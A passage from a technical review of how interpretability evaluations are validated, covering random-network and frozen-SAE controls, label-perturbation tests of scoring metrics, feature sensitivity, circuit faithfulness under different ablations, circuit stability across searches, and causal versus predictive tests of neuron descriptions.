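A high score on a random network can be accurate. In the step-0 and re-randomised versions, every occurrence of a word still starts from the same vector, and the layers preserve much of that structure. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz + noise, where only a few entries of z are large. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z + W · noise, which has the same sparse coefficients z but new directions WD. An SAE can therefore find features in the output even if W is random. Heap and colleagues' experiments on small artificial networks suggest that random nonlinear layers may also add sparse structure, but the experiments do not establish which effect matters more in language models.

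Their examples fit this account. One feature of a step-0 model activates on the word "papers", whether the text is about academic writing or car documents. A feature of a re-randomised model activates on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov". A description that named the word or the letters would be true and predict the activations well. The noise control also supports this account. It keeps the learned weights and removes only the fixed link between words and vectors, and the scores fall to chance. The scores therefore depend on a consistent relation between text and activation, but that relation need not come from training.

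The paper's first title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, could be read to mean that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. The retitled version explicitly does not claim this, and its title attributes the problem to the metrics.

Heap and colleagues also looked for a measure that does separate the two. For each feature they computed the entropy of its activation over tokens:

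entropy = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

where p_t is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token t in its strongest passages. A feature that activates only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that spreads its activation evenly over four tokens has an entropy of 2. Entropy rises through the layers of the trained models but not of the randomised ones. It isn't a measure of quality by itself, because the noise control has high entropy too. In the randomised models, however, features with high entropy tend to have low fuzzing scores, whereas the trained model has some features that are high on both.

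The random-network control shows that a high average score doesn't prove an SAE has found learned computation. The control can't be used to identify which features of a trained model are unimportant. A feature that detects a single word may still affect the model's output, and only intervening on that feature can test whether it does.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and restricted the SAE instead. The encoder weights (W_E) control a feature's reading side, and the decoder weights (W_D) its writing side. Besides ordinary SAEs, they trained three restricted versions:

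- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay at random values.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights stay at random values, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

For the explanation-based score, GPT-4o-mini described 200 features from each SAE and then labelled 50 activating and 50 inactive passages per feature. The score is the share of correct labels, so chance is 0.5. On Gemma 2 2B, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.90 and its soft-frozen version 0.88, in one run each. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

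The soft-frozen SAE's 0.88 is weaker evidence against the score than it appears. Descriptions predict when a feature activates, which depends on the encoder, and this SAE's encoder is fully trainable, so the 0.88 doesn't show much about how random activation patterns would score. The frozen encoder is the closer control, and its score is considerably lower. The features that still score above 0.7 may have simple patterns that a random direction picks up from Gemma's structured activations, much as in the random networks.

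The limit of 0.8 also leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value and reach 0.6 with another direction at right angles to that starting value, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any of their 73,728 soft-frozen directions could match a given concept direction exactly is below 1 in 10³¹⁵, but partial matches remain easy. They tried stricter limits of 0.9 and 0.95 for their other measures but not for the explanation-based score.

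Those other measures include a causal one. To test editing, the researchers run the model on a fact about Paris, replace some of the SAE features with their values for Tokyo, and check two things: whether the model now places Paris in Japan, and whether it still gives the right answer about the language that people in Paris speak. The editing score averages success on the two. A further measure, probing, tests how well a simple classifier can recognise a concept such as positive sentiment from one feature. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma, with the starting values that the paper uses for each version in its main experiments:

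| Version | Share of variance reconstructed | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues say their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but they pick the best baseline for each measure. The frozen decoder comes close on probing but does badly on editing. Its editing score of 0.55 is barely above the roughly 0.5 that an edit with no effect would get for preserving the other fact while failing to change the target one. At a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, even the fully trained SAEs score only 0.51 to 0.53, so a small gap there is weak evidence that a baseline matches them. Across both models, the trained SAEs did significantly better at editing than the fully frozen ones in 20 of 24 comparisons.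 They did significantly better than the soft-frozen ones in none of six, though each comparison used only three seeds.

The soft-frozen result rules out using a high explanation-based score as evidence about the decoder. The score never uses the decoder's directions, which researchers steer with.

A more direct test would use data whose true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 directions that differed widely in how often they occurred. Three of four SAE types reconstructed 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequent. This is strong evidence against relying on reconstruction. The same method can't test explanation-based scores, because artificial activations have no accompanying text to describe.

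### Descriptions with altered labels

Another kind of control changes the description and keeps the component fixed. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, treat a description as a list of labels, with a 1 for every input that fits it and a 0 for every other input. They then damage a correct list in two ways:

- **Missing labels:** they change each 1 to 0 with a probability of one half. This imitates a description that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a neuron that activates on all cats.
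- **Extra labels:** they change randomly chosen 0s to 1s until there are about twice as many 1s. This imitates a description that is too broad, such as "animals" for a neuron that activates only on dogs.

A useful metric should drop in both cases. Oikarinen and colleagues count a drop of more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they pass a metric if it drops for more than 90% of neurons. They ran both tests on real components of vision and language models and on simulated neurons that match their concept perfectly. Only five of 18 metrics passed everything: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score, Jaccard overlap and the area under the precision-recall curve. For four of the 18, the shares of real components with a drop were:

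| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation, inputs chosen at random | 99% | 100% |
| Pearson correlation, half the inputs chosen for strong activation | 88% | 60% |
| AUC | 95% | 59% |
| Jaccard overlap | 94% | 100% |

AUC is the usual metric for detection and fuzzing, and Bills and colleagues used a mixture of strongly activating and random inputs for simulation. The common versions of all three scores are therefore poor tests of whether a description is too broad.

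AUC and detection tests can miss overly broad descriptions because most features rarely activate. If a feature activates on 10 of 10,000 passages, a description that fits those 10 and 10 others wrongly includes only 10 of the 9,990 inactive passages. Its AUC is (1 + 0.999) / 2 = 0.9995, while its Jaccard overlap is 0.5, compared with 1 for a description that fits only the activating passages. A description that instead misses half of the activating passages, but includes no inactive ones, has an AUC of 0.75. A detection test with ten random inactive passages would also rarely reveal that the first description is too broad, because it has only about a 1% chance of including any of the 10 passages the description wrongly fits.

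Oikarinen and colleagues got nearly the same results when they used real broader categories instead of random extra labels. They also checked the metrics on components whose correct concept they knew, such as the output neurons of image classifiers. They measured how consistently each metric scored correct descriptions above wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gets about 0. Correlation averaged 0.88 on random inputs and 0.66 on the mixed sample, while AUC averaged 0.77. This is better evidence of validity than the label tests alone, although output neurons may be easier to describe than SAE features.

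A better metric requires more judging. If a feature activates on one passage in 1,000, a random sample needs about 10,000 passages to include ten activating ones. Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing both label tests is necessary but not sufficient for a good metric. For example, the random network's "papers" feature would score highly on any of the five passing metrics if its description named the word, because that description is neither too broad nor too narrow.

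### Features that miss matching text

The weakness of AUC would matter little if features activated on nearly all the text that fits their descriptions. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate it and asked for ten similar ones. Sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which the feature activates. They left out the feature's description because an overly broad one would produce unsuitable text and make a good feature look insensitive.

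In their main experiment, Tian and colleagues used an SAE with about a million features on Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features with an explanation-based score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less and 23 had 0.2 or less. Eight features with scores above 0.9 had a sensitivity of zero. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.24. Some of the disagreement comes from the explanation-based score, since features with high sensitivity and low scores mostly looked interpretable when the researchers inspected them.

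A generated passage may fail to activate a feature because of a problem with the text rather than with the feature. To check for this, annotators compared passages with a feature's real examples without knowing where the passages came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated passages that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of 24 passages that had activated it. They rated only one of the 62 as unrelated. The annotators included at least one of the paper's authors, but the blinding makes this a fairly good check.

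The control test doesn't rule out problems with the generated passages in every case. For three of the eight zero-sensitivity features, the passages started with the words meant to activate the feature. Language models read from left to right, so the feature had no earlier context to respond to. In about 30% of all generated passages, five or fewer tokens came before the target, and failures were more common in those passages. Ten passages per feature is also a small sample. A feature that activates on a quarter of similar text would activate on none of the ten about 6% of the time. Features that never respond to similar text are therefore rare, if they exist at all, and the 82 features with a sensitivity of 0.5 or less are firmer evidence of a problem.

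A feature can have low sensitivity even if the language model has the concept. Tian and colleagues point to feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "math" stays inactive on algebra because a more specific "algebra" feature activates instead. The SAE's training encourages this because the penalty is smaller for one active feature than for two.

The test shows that a high detection score doesn't guarantee that the feature activates wherever its concept appears. It can't replace detection, because a feature that activated on every text would have a perfect sensitivity of 1. Its results also cover only 2,061 of the 10,000 features that Tian and colleagues sampled, because they excluded rare features and those that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples.

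Within those limits, sensitivity can change which SAEs look best. Wider SAEs tend to get better explanation-based scores, but their average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. The decline remained after Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often the features activate.

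## How far causal scores can be trusted to rank circuits

Researchers use faithfulness to choose between candidate circuits, and automated search methods use it, or a fast approximation of it, to decide which connections to keep. When the rest of the model receives activations from other prompts, faithfulness usually ranks circuits of clearly different quality correctly, but it is much less reliable for circuits of similar quality. When the rest of the model receives zeros, faithfulness can rank them no better than chance.

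### The replacement value is part of the question

The best-studied circuit in GPT-2 small handles indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The researchers who identified the circuit replaced all activations outside it with averages over similar sentences that contain three different names. They reported that the circuit kept 87% of the full model's gap in log-probability between the right and the wrong name. This percentage is m_circuit / m_full, which doesn't subtract m_ablated as the formula given earlier does.

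Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored the same circuit with small changes to the procedure. Scores rose substantially when they replaced the signals on individual connections instead of the output of whole components. Scores fell when they used activations from one other prompt (resampling) instead of an average, and fell again when they made replacements at every token position instead of only those outside the circuit. In the version closest to the original claim, which specifies both connections and token positions, the median score was well above 100%, meaning that the circuit separated the two names more strongly than the full model does.

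The score even depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's gaps on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The ratio of the averages is 2.5/2.5 = 100%, but the average of the ratios is (75% + 200%) / 2 = 138%. Miller and colleagues also got a higher score for the IOI circuit when they averaged the ratios. They found single prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's gap is close to zero.

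The lowest possible score can also depend on which activations are used as replacements. In another of their tasks, a model has to say whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. Replacing every activation with an average leaves the model right about a third of the time, the same as guessing. Using activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport leaves it right 0% of the time, because the replacement supplies a wrong answer.

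These choices change what the circuit has to do. Averages and resampled activations preserve whatever is constant across the prompts, such as the fact that a name should come next. Zeros remove that information too, so a circuit tested with zeros must include the parts of the model that determine that a name should come next.

Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on a tiny transformer whose correct circuit was known because other researchers had compiled it from a program. The program computes the share of characters so far that are x's. One connection carries only the position of each character. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling preserves this information and the correct circuit can omit the connection. If the connection is set to zero instead, the information is lost, so the correct circuit must include it. Three search algorithms had seemed to miss part of the correct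 circuit, but they used resampling and were compared with a reference circuit that assumed zeros. All three recovered the circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues used the matching reference and adapted two of the algorithms to score connections.

### Comparing circuits of equal size

Two faithfulness scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same replacement. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* whether the higher-scoring circuit is the better one even when the replacement is the same. They compared only circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit could score higher simply by keeping more of the model.

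Four of their tasks have published circuits in language models. Besides IOI, these are Greater-Than (completing a span of years with a later year), Docstring (completing the documentation of a Python function) and Acronym (predicting the letters of an acronym). For each circuit they computed two numbers:

F = −average of Σ p log(p / q), over 100 validation prompts

Q = share of answers that match the full model's, over 100 other prompts

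Here p is the full model's probability for each possible next token and q is the circuit's. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when p and q are identical, so a higher F is better. Q always uses resampling, while F uses resampling, averages or zeros. For Greater-Than, Q instead counts how often the circuit gives a valid later year.

A misranking is a pair in which one circuit has the higher Q and the other has the higher F. Here is an invented pair, on two prompts where the model chooses between two names:

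| | Full model | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, prompt 1 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.90 / 0.10 |
| Probabilities, prompt 2 | 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.45 / 0.55 |
| F | 0 | −0.113 | −0.010 |
| Q | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Circuit A gives the full model's answer on both prompts. Circuit B gets the second answer wrong but has the better faithfulness score. If the validation and held-out prompts both resemble these two, faithfulness ranks the two circuits in the wrong order.

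To test the score without involving a search method, Geng and colleagues edited the published circuits. They removed between one component and 75% of the circuit and added the same number of components from outside it, at random. They then compared the edited circuits with one another. The misranking rates were:

| Task | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
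| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On Greater-Than with zeros, tossing a coin would have produced fewer misrankings.

They also ran four automated search methods 30 times each per task, with a different random seed each time, and compared the distinct circuits that each method returned:

| Method | How it chooses connections | Misranked, resampling |
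|---|---|---|
| EAP | Estimates each connection's effect from gradients | 15.9% |
| EAP-IG | Averages the gradients over steps between two inputs | 24.4% |
| ACDC | Removes connections in turn and keeps those that matter | 20.6% |
| Edge-SP | Learns which connections to keep | 13.2% |

The rates are higher here because the circuits are closer in quality, whereas the edited circuits include many pairs that are easy to rank. On IOI, average agreement with the full model falls from 99% after one swap to 48% after swapping 75% of the circuit, and nearly any score could separate the two groups. Among IOI circuits with a single swap, faithfulness misranked 26% of pairs, compared with 6.1% overall.

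The counts of misranked and tied pairs can also be turned into Kendall's tau, the measure of rank agreement introduced earlier. For the four language-model tasks together:

| | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited circuits: tau | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Edited circuits: misranked by 5 points of Q or more | 0.7% | 5.9% | 21.0% |
| Search results: tau | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Search results: misranked by 5 points of Q or more | 0.7% | 2.6% | 9.5% |

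When faithfulness is measured with resample ablation, choosing the more faithful circuit rarely leads to a much worse Q. The faithfulness ranking of the circuits found by the search has almost no relation to their ranking by Q when zero ablation is used instead.

Other formulas for faithfulness do not remove the problem. For the search results under resampling, the difference in logits (the model's raw scores) between right and wrong answers misranked 16.4% of pairs, the difference in probability misranked 17.6%, and KL divergence misranked 18.0%.

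### Why the two rankings differ

Many of the misrankings under resampling may be sampling noise. Geng and colleagues run each of the 100 held-out prompts with three sources of replacement activations, which gives 300 answers on tasks with one answer per prompt. Among misranked search results, the median gap in Q is 0.67 percentage points, or two answers out of 300. If two circuits each agree with the full model 98% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the standard error of the gap is about 1 to 2 points, so another 100 prompts could easily reverse the order. The reported misranking rates of 13.2% to 24.4% include these near-ties because the count has no minimum gap.

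KL divergence and answer agreement can also differ without either being wrong. In the invented pair, circuit B gets one answer wrong because the full model was nearly undecided, while circuit A badly understates the model's confidence on the other prompt. A researcher who wants to explain the model's probabilities could reasonably choose B. Geng and colleagues accept that the two measures need not agree, but argue that the size of the losses is what matters. That argument is strong for zeros, where the median loss among misranked edited circuits is 14 points, but weak for resampling, where it is 1 point.

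Their explanation is "context distortion". A circuit's components take input from the rest of the model, so replacing the rest changes the conditions they work under. One circuit may score higher than another because it still works after the replacement, even if it explains the model's normal behaviour less well.

To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the search results, half from the four language-model tasks and half from small models with known circuits. Every pair had a gap in Q of at least 0.5 points, and its misranking held on both sets of prompts. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random choices of groups of connections outside the circuits, covering 5% to 80% of the groups, and restored the signals that those connections carry in the full model on the same prompt. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one choice reversed the faithfulness ranking on both the validation and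 held-out prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough to reverse it.

The held-out check shows that these reversals don't depend on one set of prompts. But requiring only one success in 50 attempts is a lenient test. At the 5% level, 72 pairs reversed on the validation prompts within ten attempts, as expected if each attempt had an independent 12% chance of success. Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls. A useful control would run the same search on correctly ranked pairs. If restoring signals also reversed most of those, the experiment would show that rankings are sensitive to context, but not that restored signals tend to correct them. Context distortion is a plausible cause of the large failures, but the 96% figure doesn't establish how many of the others it explains.

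### Calibrating scores on known answers

A more basic objection is that Q is itself measured by running a circuit with resampled activations. The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% on Greater-Than shows that zeros and resampling rank the same circuits differently, but it counts as a failure of zeros only because resampling is the standard. If Geng and colleagues had measured Q with zeros, resampling might have looked like the faulty method.

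Published circuits can't establish how far causal scores can be trusted to rank circuits, because the published circuits may be incomplete. The published Docstring circuit matches the full model's answer on only 34% of held-out prompts, compared with an average of 37% for the circuits that Edge-SP found.

A known-answer test avoids this by starting from a model whose circuit the researchers chose themselves. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides a collection of such models. To build one, the researchers assign each step of a simple program to a component of a small transformer. During training, they copy a component's activation from a run on one input into a run on another, and adjust the weights until the output changes as it would in the program. A stricter version also prevents components outside the circuit from affecting the output. The resulting weights are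 more realistic than those of a model compiled directly from the program, and the correct circuit is still known.

Geng and colleagues compared the known circuit in each of ten InterpBench models with edited copies of it, making 1,769 pairs in all. Faithfulness misranked 2.8% of the pairs with resampling, 4.7% with averages and 30.5% with zeros. The circuits in each pair misranked under resampling differed by less than 5 points of Q. In one model, the known circuit reproduces 99.9% of the full model's answers. Thirty edited copies that lacked three quarters of its connections reproduced about 11% on average, yet all 30 had higher faithfulness than the known circuit with zeros, while none did with resampling.

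This is much better evidence against zero ablation than the Greater-Than result, because a circuit missing most of the known mechanism shouldn't get the better score. But it doesn't make resampling a neutral standard. InterpBench models are trained by swapping activations between inputs, as resampling does, so their known circuits may be correct specifically for resampling.

The test is also fairly easy. Geng and colleagues had to expand one model's circuit from 30 listed connections to 587 to reproduce its known computation as a set of connections, and swapping one of the 587 barely changes the answers. Recognising an intact circuit beside a heavily damaged copy is easier than choosing between two good search results. InterpBench may understate how hard it is to rank circuits in language models. Excluding pairs with equal Q, faithfulness with resampling misranked 14% of the search results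 on InterpBench and 21% on the four language-model tasks.

Written explanations of a model's decisions can also be tested against known answers. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) creates these answers by editing the model. Suppose a researcher edits a model so that it places the Golden Gate Bridge in Lisbon, then asks it whether the bridge is in Europe, and the model outputs "yes". If the edit worked, an explanation that cites Lisbon is faithful, while one that cites Paris supports the same answer but is unfaithful. A metric's "diagnosticity" is how often it scores the faithful explanation in such a pair higher.

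The Causal Diagnosticity benchmark covers fact-checking, analogies, object counting and multi-step reasoning. The best metric overall was Filler Tokens, which replaces the model's written reasoning with meaningless tokens and measures the effect on its answer. Results varied across tasks and models. Continuous metrics generally did better than yes-or-no metrics but could be sensitive to noise and the choice of model.

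The labels can be wrong. If an edit changes the model's answer without changing the fact the model relies on, the explanation labelled faithful is wrong. The ranking of metrics also concerns written explanations, so it gives no direct guidance on which circuit score to use. Circuit scores can still be tested with the same method, which is to create one good and one bad explanation and count how often the score distinguishes them.

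### Different searches return different circuits

Ranking matters more if a search can return many different circuits for one behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured how much the circuits vary on IOI, Greater-Than and a verb-agreement task, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B.

They first measured the effects of single connections in GPT-2 small. When they computed the effects exactly, the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. With EAP's gradient estimates, it often exceeded the mean.

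The averages can still be useful despite this variation. Over 100 independent prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of 5% of the mean, and a standard deviation equal to the mean gives 10%. The instability probably arises at the cut-off for inclusion in the circuit. If many connections have similar average effects, small errors determine which ones are included.

Méloux and colleagues then reran EAP-IG on changed data and measured the Jaccard overlap between the circuits' connections. For the bootstrap, they drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement, so that some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. The averages over models and tasks were:

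| Change to the data | Overlap between circuits | Answers that differ from the full model's |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of 20 connections each share about 14 of them at an overlap of 0.56, and about 18 at 0.80. Bootstrap overlap also varied widely around its average, depending on the model and task. It was perfect for verb agreement in GPT-2 small, but only 0.33 to 0.42 for IOI and Greater-Than in the Llama models.

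Méloux and colleagues interpret the table as showing that circuits are sensitive to sampling noise but fairly robust to changes in wording. That is doubtful, because a new dataset also contains sampling noise and should vary about as much as a bootstrap one. The errors differ more than resampled prompts can easily explain. On IOI, the base Llama model's circuits gave a different answer from the full model 66% of the time in the bootstrap runs and 15% with new datasets. Some other part of the procedure probably differed between the experiments, so the 0.561 may overstate how much ordinary sampling changes a circuit.

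The results for different search settings don't depend on that comparison. On Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one setting of EAP-IG returned 28 connections. When Méloux and colleagues combined the scores by median instead of sum, and used activations from other prompts instead of averages, it returned ten connections, only three of them among the original 28 (an overlap of 0.086). The two circuits differed from the full model on 19% and 20% of answers, so this measure gives almost no reason to choose one over the other.

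On IOI, two settings returned circuits that shared only one connection (an overlap of 0.071) and again had equal error rates. This is weaker evidence that one behaviour has several good explanations, because both circuits disagreed with the full model on 69% of answers. The same experiment also shows that error depends on the replacement values. Two settings returned an identical circuit of six connections, but its error was 69% when the replacement values were activations from other prompts and 82% when they were averages.

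Circuits can have low overlap and still share a stable core of connections. When Méloux and colleagues varied all the settings at once for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, they obtained 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in any circuit, and a handful appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. Jaccard overlap gives these few connections the same weight as those that appear less consistently. A claim about the core could therefore be reliable even if the full list of connections isn't.

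They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. Of their eight combinations of model and task, only verb agreement in GPT-2 small qualifies. *Certified Circuits* (2026), a later paper, responds to such findings with a search method that aims to guarantee the same circuit under limited changes to the dataset. Such a guarantee would show that the result is reliable, but not that it is valid. The paper contrasts its method with concurrent work that certifies the faithfulness of a fixed circuit under small changes to the input.

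## The same explanation tested by prediction and by intervention

A circuit is a causal claim from the start, but a written description of a neuron or feature usually begins as a guess about the text that activates it. When researchers score the same description by both prediction and intervention, they find that good predictions are weak evidence that the component has the effect the description suggests. This is partly because most descriptions are based only on activating text. Descriptions based on a feature's effects do better on causal tests but still fail for many features.

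### Two early tests of the same descriptions

Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. They relied mainly on simulation scores but compared them with an ablation score. To compute the ablation score, they replaced a neuron's real activations with those GPT-4 predicted from its description and measured how much the model's output changed. Good predictions should leave the output nearly the same. Puri and colleagues list this work among the evidence that activation-based and output-based measures often correlate.

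Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, judged the same descriptions much less favorably. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with simulation scores of at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron. On average, 64% of the strings that fit a description activated its neuron, and the description covered 50% of the strings that activated the neuron. One neuron described as responding to four-digit years activated on 1959 but not on 2003. The average F1 score, which combines the two percentages, was 0.56, compared with 0 for descriptions paired with random neurons.

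The F1 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation scores, so among the best-scoring descriptions, a higher simulation score is no reason to trust one more than another. Simulation scores could still be informative over a wider range, since all 300 lay between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little room for a correlation.

For the causal test, Huang and colleagues grouped the descriptions by concept: numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together cover 27% of all the descriptions. They then used activation patching. For example, they ran the model on "The capital of Canada is", replaced the activations of some neurons with their values from a prompt about another country, and checked whether the model now gave that country's capital. This test needs no judge, because each swap has one correct answer. They chose the neurons to swap within a layer in three ways:

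- **By description:** the neurons with the highest-scoring descriptions for the concept.
- **By activation:** the neurons whose activations best tracked the concept in the test prompts.
- **At random.**

Neurons chosen by description did about as well as random ones, or somewhat better for number concepts. Neurons chosen by activation did far better than both. In the first layer, the top 20% of them accounted for 80% of the causal effect. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as expected.

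They rightly present this as a failure of the descriptions to identify causes. But choosing neurons by activation succeeded, and that method also uses only activations, without interventions. So neurons that track a concept do tend to carry it through to the answer, at least in groups, and the descriptions may have failed mainly because they predicted activations poorly. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the activation method used the test prompts, which GPT-4 had never seen.

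Single neurons may also be too small a unit. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise each concept from neuron activations. It reached an F1 of 0.73 with 16 neurons that had similar descriptions and 0.69 with 16 random neurons. If the information is spread that widely, swapping one correctly described neuron might change nothing.

The two papers differ in tone largely because their causal tests measure different things. A neuron could activate on years but have no effect except to make a comma more likely. If GPT-4 predicts its activations perfectly, substituting the predictions leaves the output unchanged, and the neuron gets a perfect ablation score. But on the prompt "The year after 2023 is", swapping in the neuron's activation from a prompt about 2000 won't make the model answer 2001, so the neuron fails the patching test. The ablation score measures whether errors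 in the predicted activations affect the output, so accurate predictions score well even if nobody knows what the neuron does.

### Three tests that steer the model

Later researchers mostly tested SAE features, and they steered the model instead of swapping activations between prompts. Paulo and colleagues call their version intervention scoring. Puri and colleagues include a steering measure, which they call faithfulness, among the four measures in FADE. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, use a three-way choice. The designs differ in several respects:

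| | Intervention scoring | FADE | Three-way choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Adds to the feature's activation from the last prompt token onwards | Multiplies a neuron's activation, or uses multiples of an SAE feature's largest recorded activation | Holds the activation at a high value on every token |
| Strength | Equal change in next-token probabilities | Best of several multipliers | Four levels, each with an equal change in next-token probabilities |
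| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
| Judge's task | Give the probability of the description after reading the text | Rate how clearly the text expresses the concept | Pick the set of texts that fits the description |
| Score if steering has no effect | About 0 | About 0 | About 1/3 |

Intervention scoring compares the judge's probabilities for the description after steered and ordinary text:

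score = average of [log p(description | steered text) − log p(description | ordinary text)]

If the judge gives "reputation" a probability of 0.02 after a steered passage and 0.001 after an ordinary one, that pair contributes log 20, or about 3.0. At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, SAE features scored higher than random directions, and they scored higher with their own descriptions than with shuffled ones. The score therefore passes the kind of control test that many explanation-based scores fail.

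Paulo and colleagues report a slight negative correlation between intervention scores and fuzzing scores. But the two scores evaluate different descriptions of each feature, so the correlation doesn't show how well an input description predicts the feature's effects.

The correlation is weak evidence, even about features. van der Ben and colleagues found that fuzzing scores are not very repeatable, and this noise can hide a stronger relation. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, both wrote and judged the output descriptions, so it may have favoured its own wording. Intervention scores are also low throughout the early layers, where they show little correlation with fuzzing scores.

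FADE does hold the description fixed. Besides purity and faithfulness, which an earlier section defined, it includes two further measures of prediction. For clarity, a language model writes new passages from the description, and the researchers check whether these activate the feature more strongly than random natural text does. Responsiveness makes the same comparison between natural passages that the judge rates as expressing the concept and those that it rates as not expressing it. Both use

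|2 × AUC − 1|

so if the concept passages give the stronger activation in 90% of pairs, the score is 0.8.

As a formula, the faithfulness score is

(best share − share at zero) / (1 − share at zero)

where each share is the proportion of continuations that express the concept. If 2% express it with the feature switched off and 20% do at the best steering strength, the score is 0.18 / 0.98, or about 0.18.

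Puri and colleagues changed the model that writes the descriptions while keeping the steering method the same. These are averages for an SAE on Gemma 2 2B:

| Measure | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Responsiveness | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Purity | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Faithfulness | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

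Very bad descriptions score badly on every metric. With explainers larger than 8B, the predictive scores keep rising but the causal score stays about the same. Giving the explainer more worked examples in its prompt has the same result. Going from none to 20 raised clarity from 0.53 to 0.61, while faithfulness went from 0.17 to 0.16. Predictive scores can therefore improve without the causal score improving, though these averages can't show whether the individual features with clear descriptions are also the ones that steer well.

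The faithfulness score is also flawed, because the researchers set the strength of the intervention differently for neurons and SAE features. They multiplied a neuron's current activation, but used multiples of the largest recorded activation for SAE features. A neuron that is nearly inactive on a random passage stays nearly inactive when its activation is multiplied by ten. Neurons in the same model averaged 0.67 for clarity and only 0.01 for faithfulness. Some of the difference in faithfulness between neurons and SAE features may come from the strength of the intervention, so the low score is weaker evidence than it appears that neurons lack the effects in their descriptions.

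Taking the best of several steering strengths also raises the score, since random variation makes one of them look good even when none has any effect. But a feature that suppresses a concept gets almost no credit, because most concepts are too rare in ordinary continuations for a reduction to show. Puri and colleagues acknowledge the suppression problem, and that they don't check whether the steered text makes sense.

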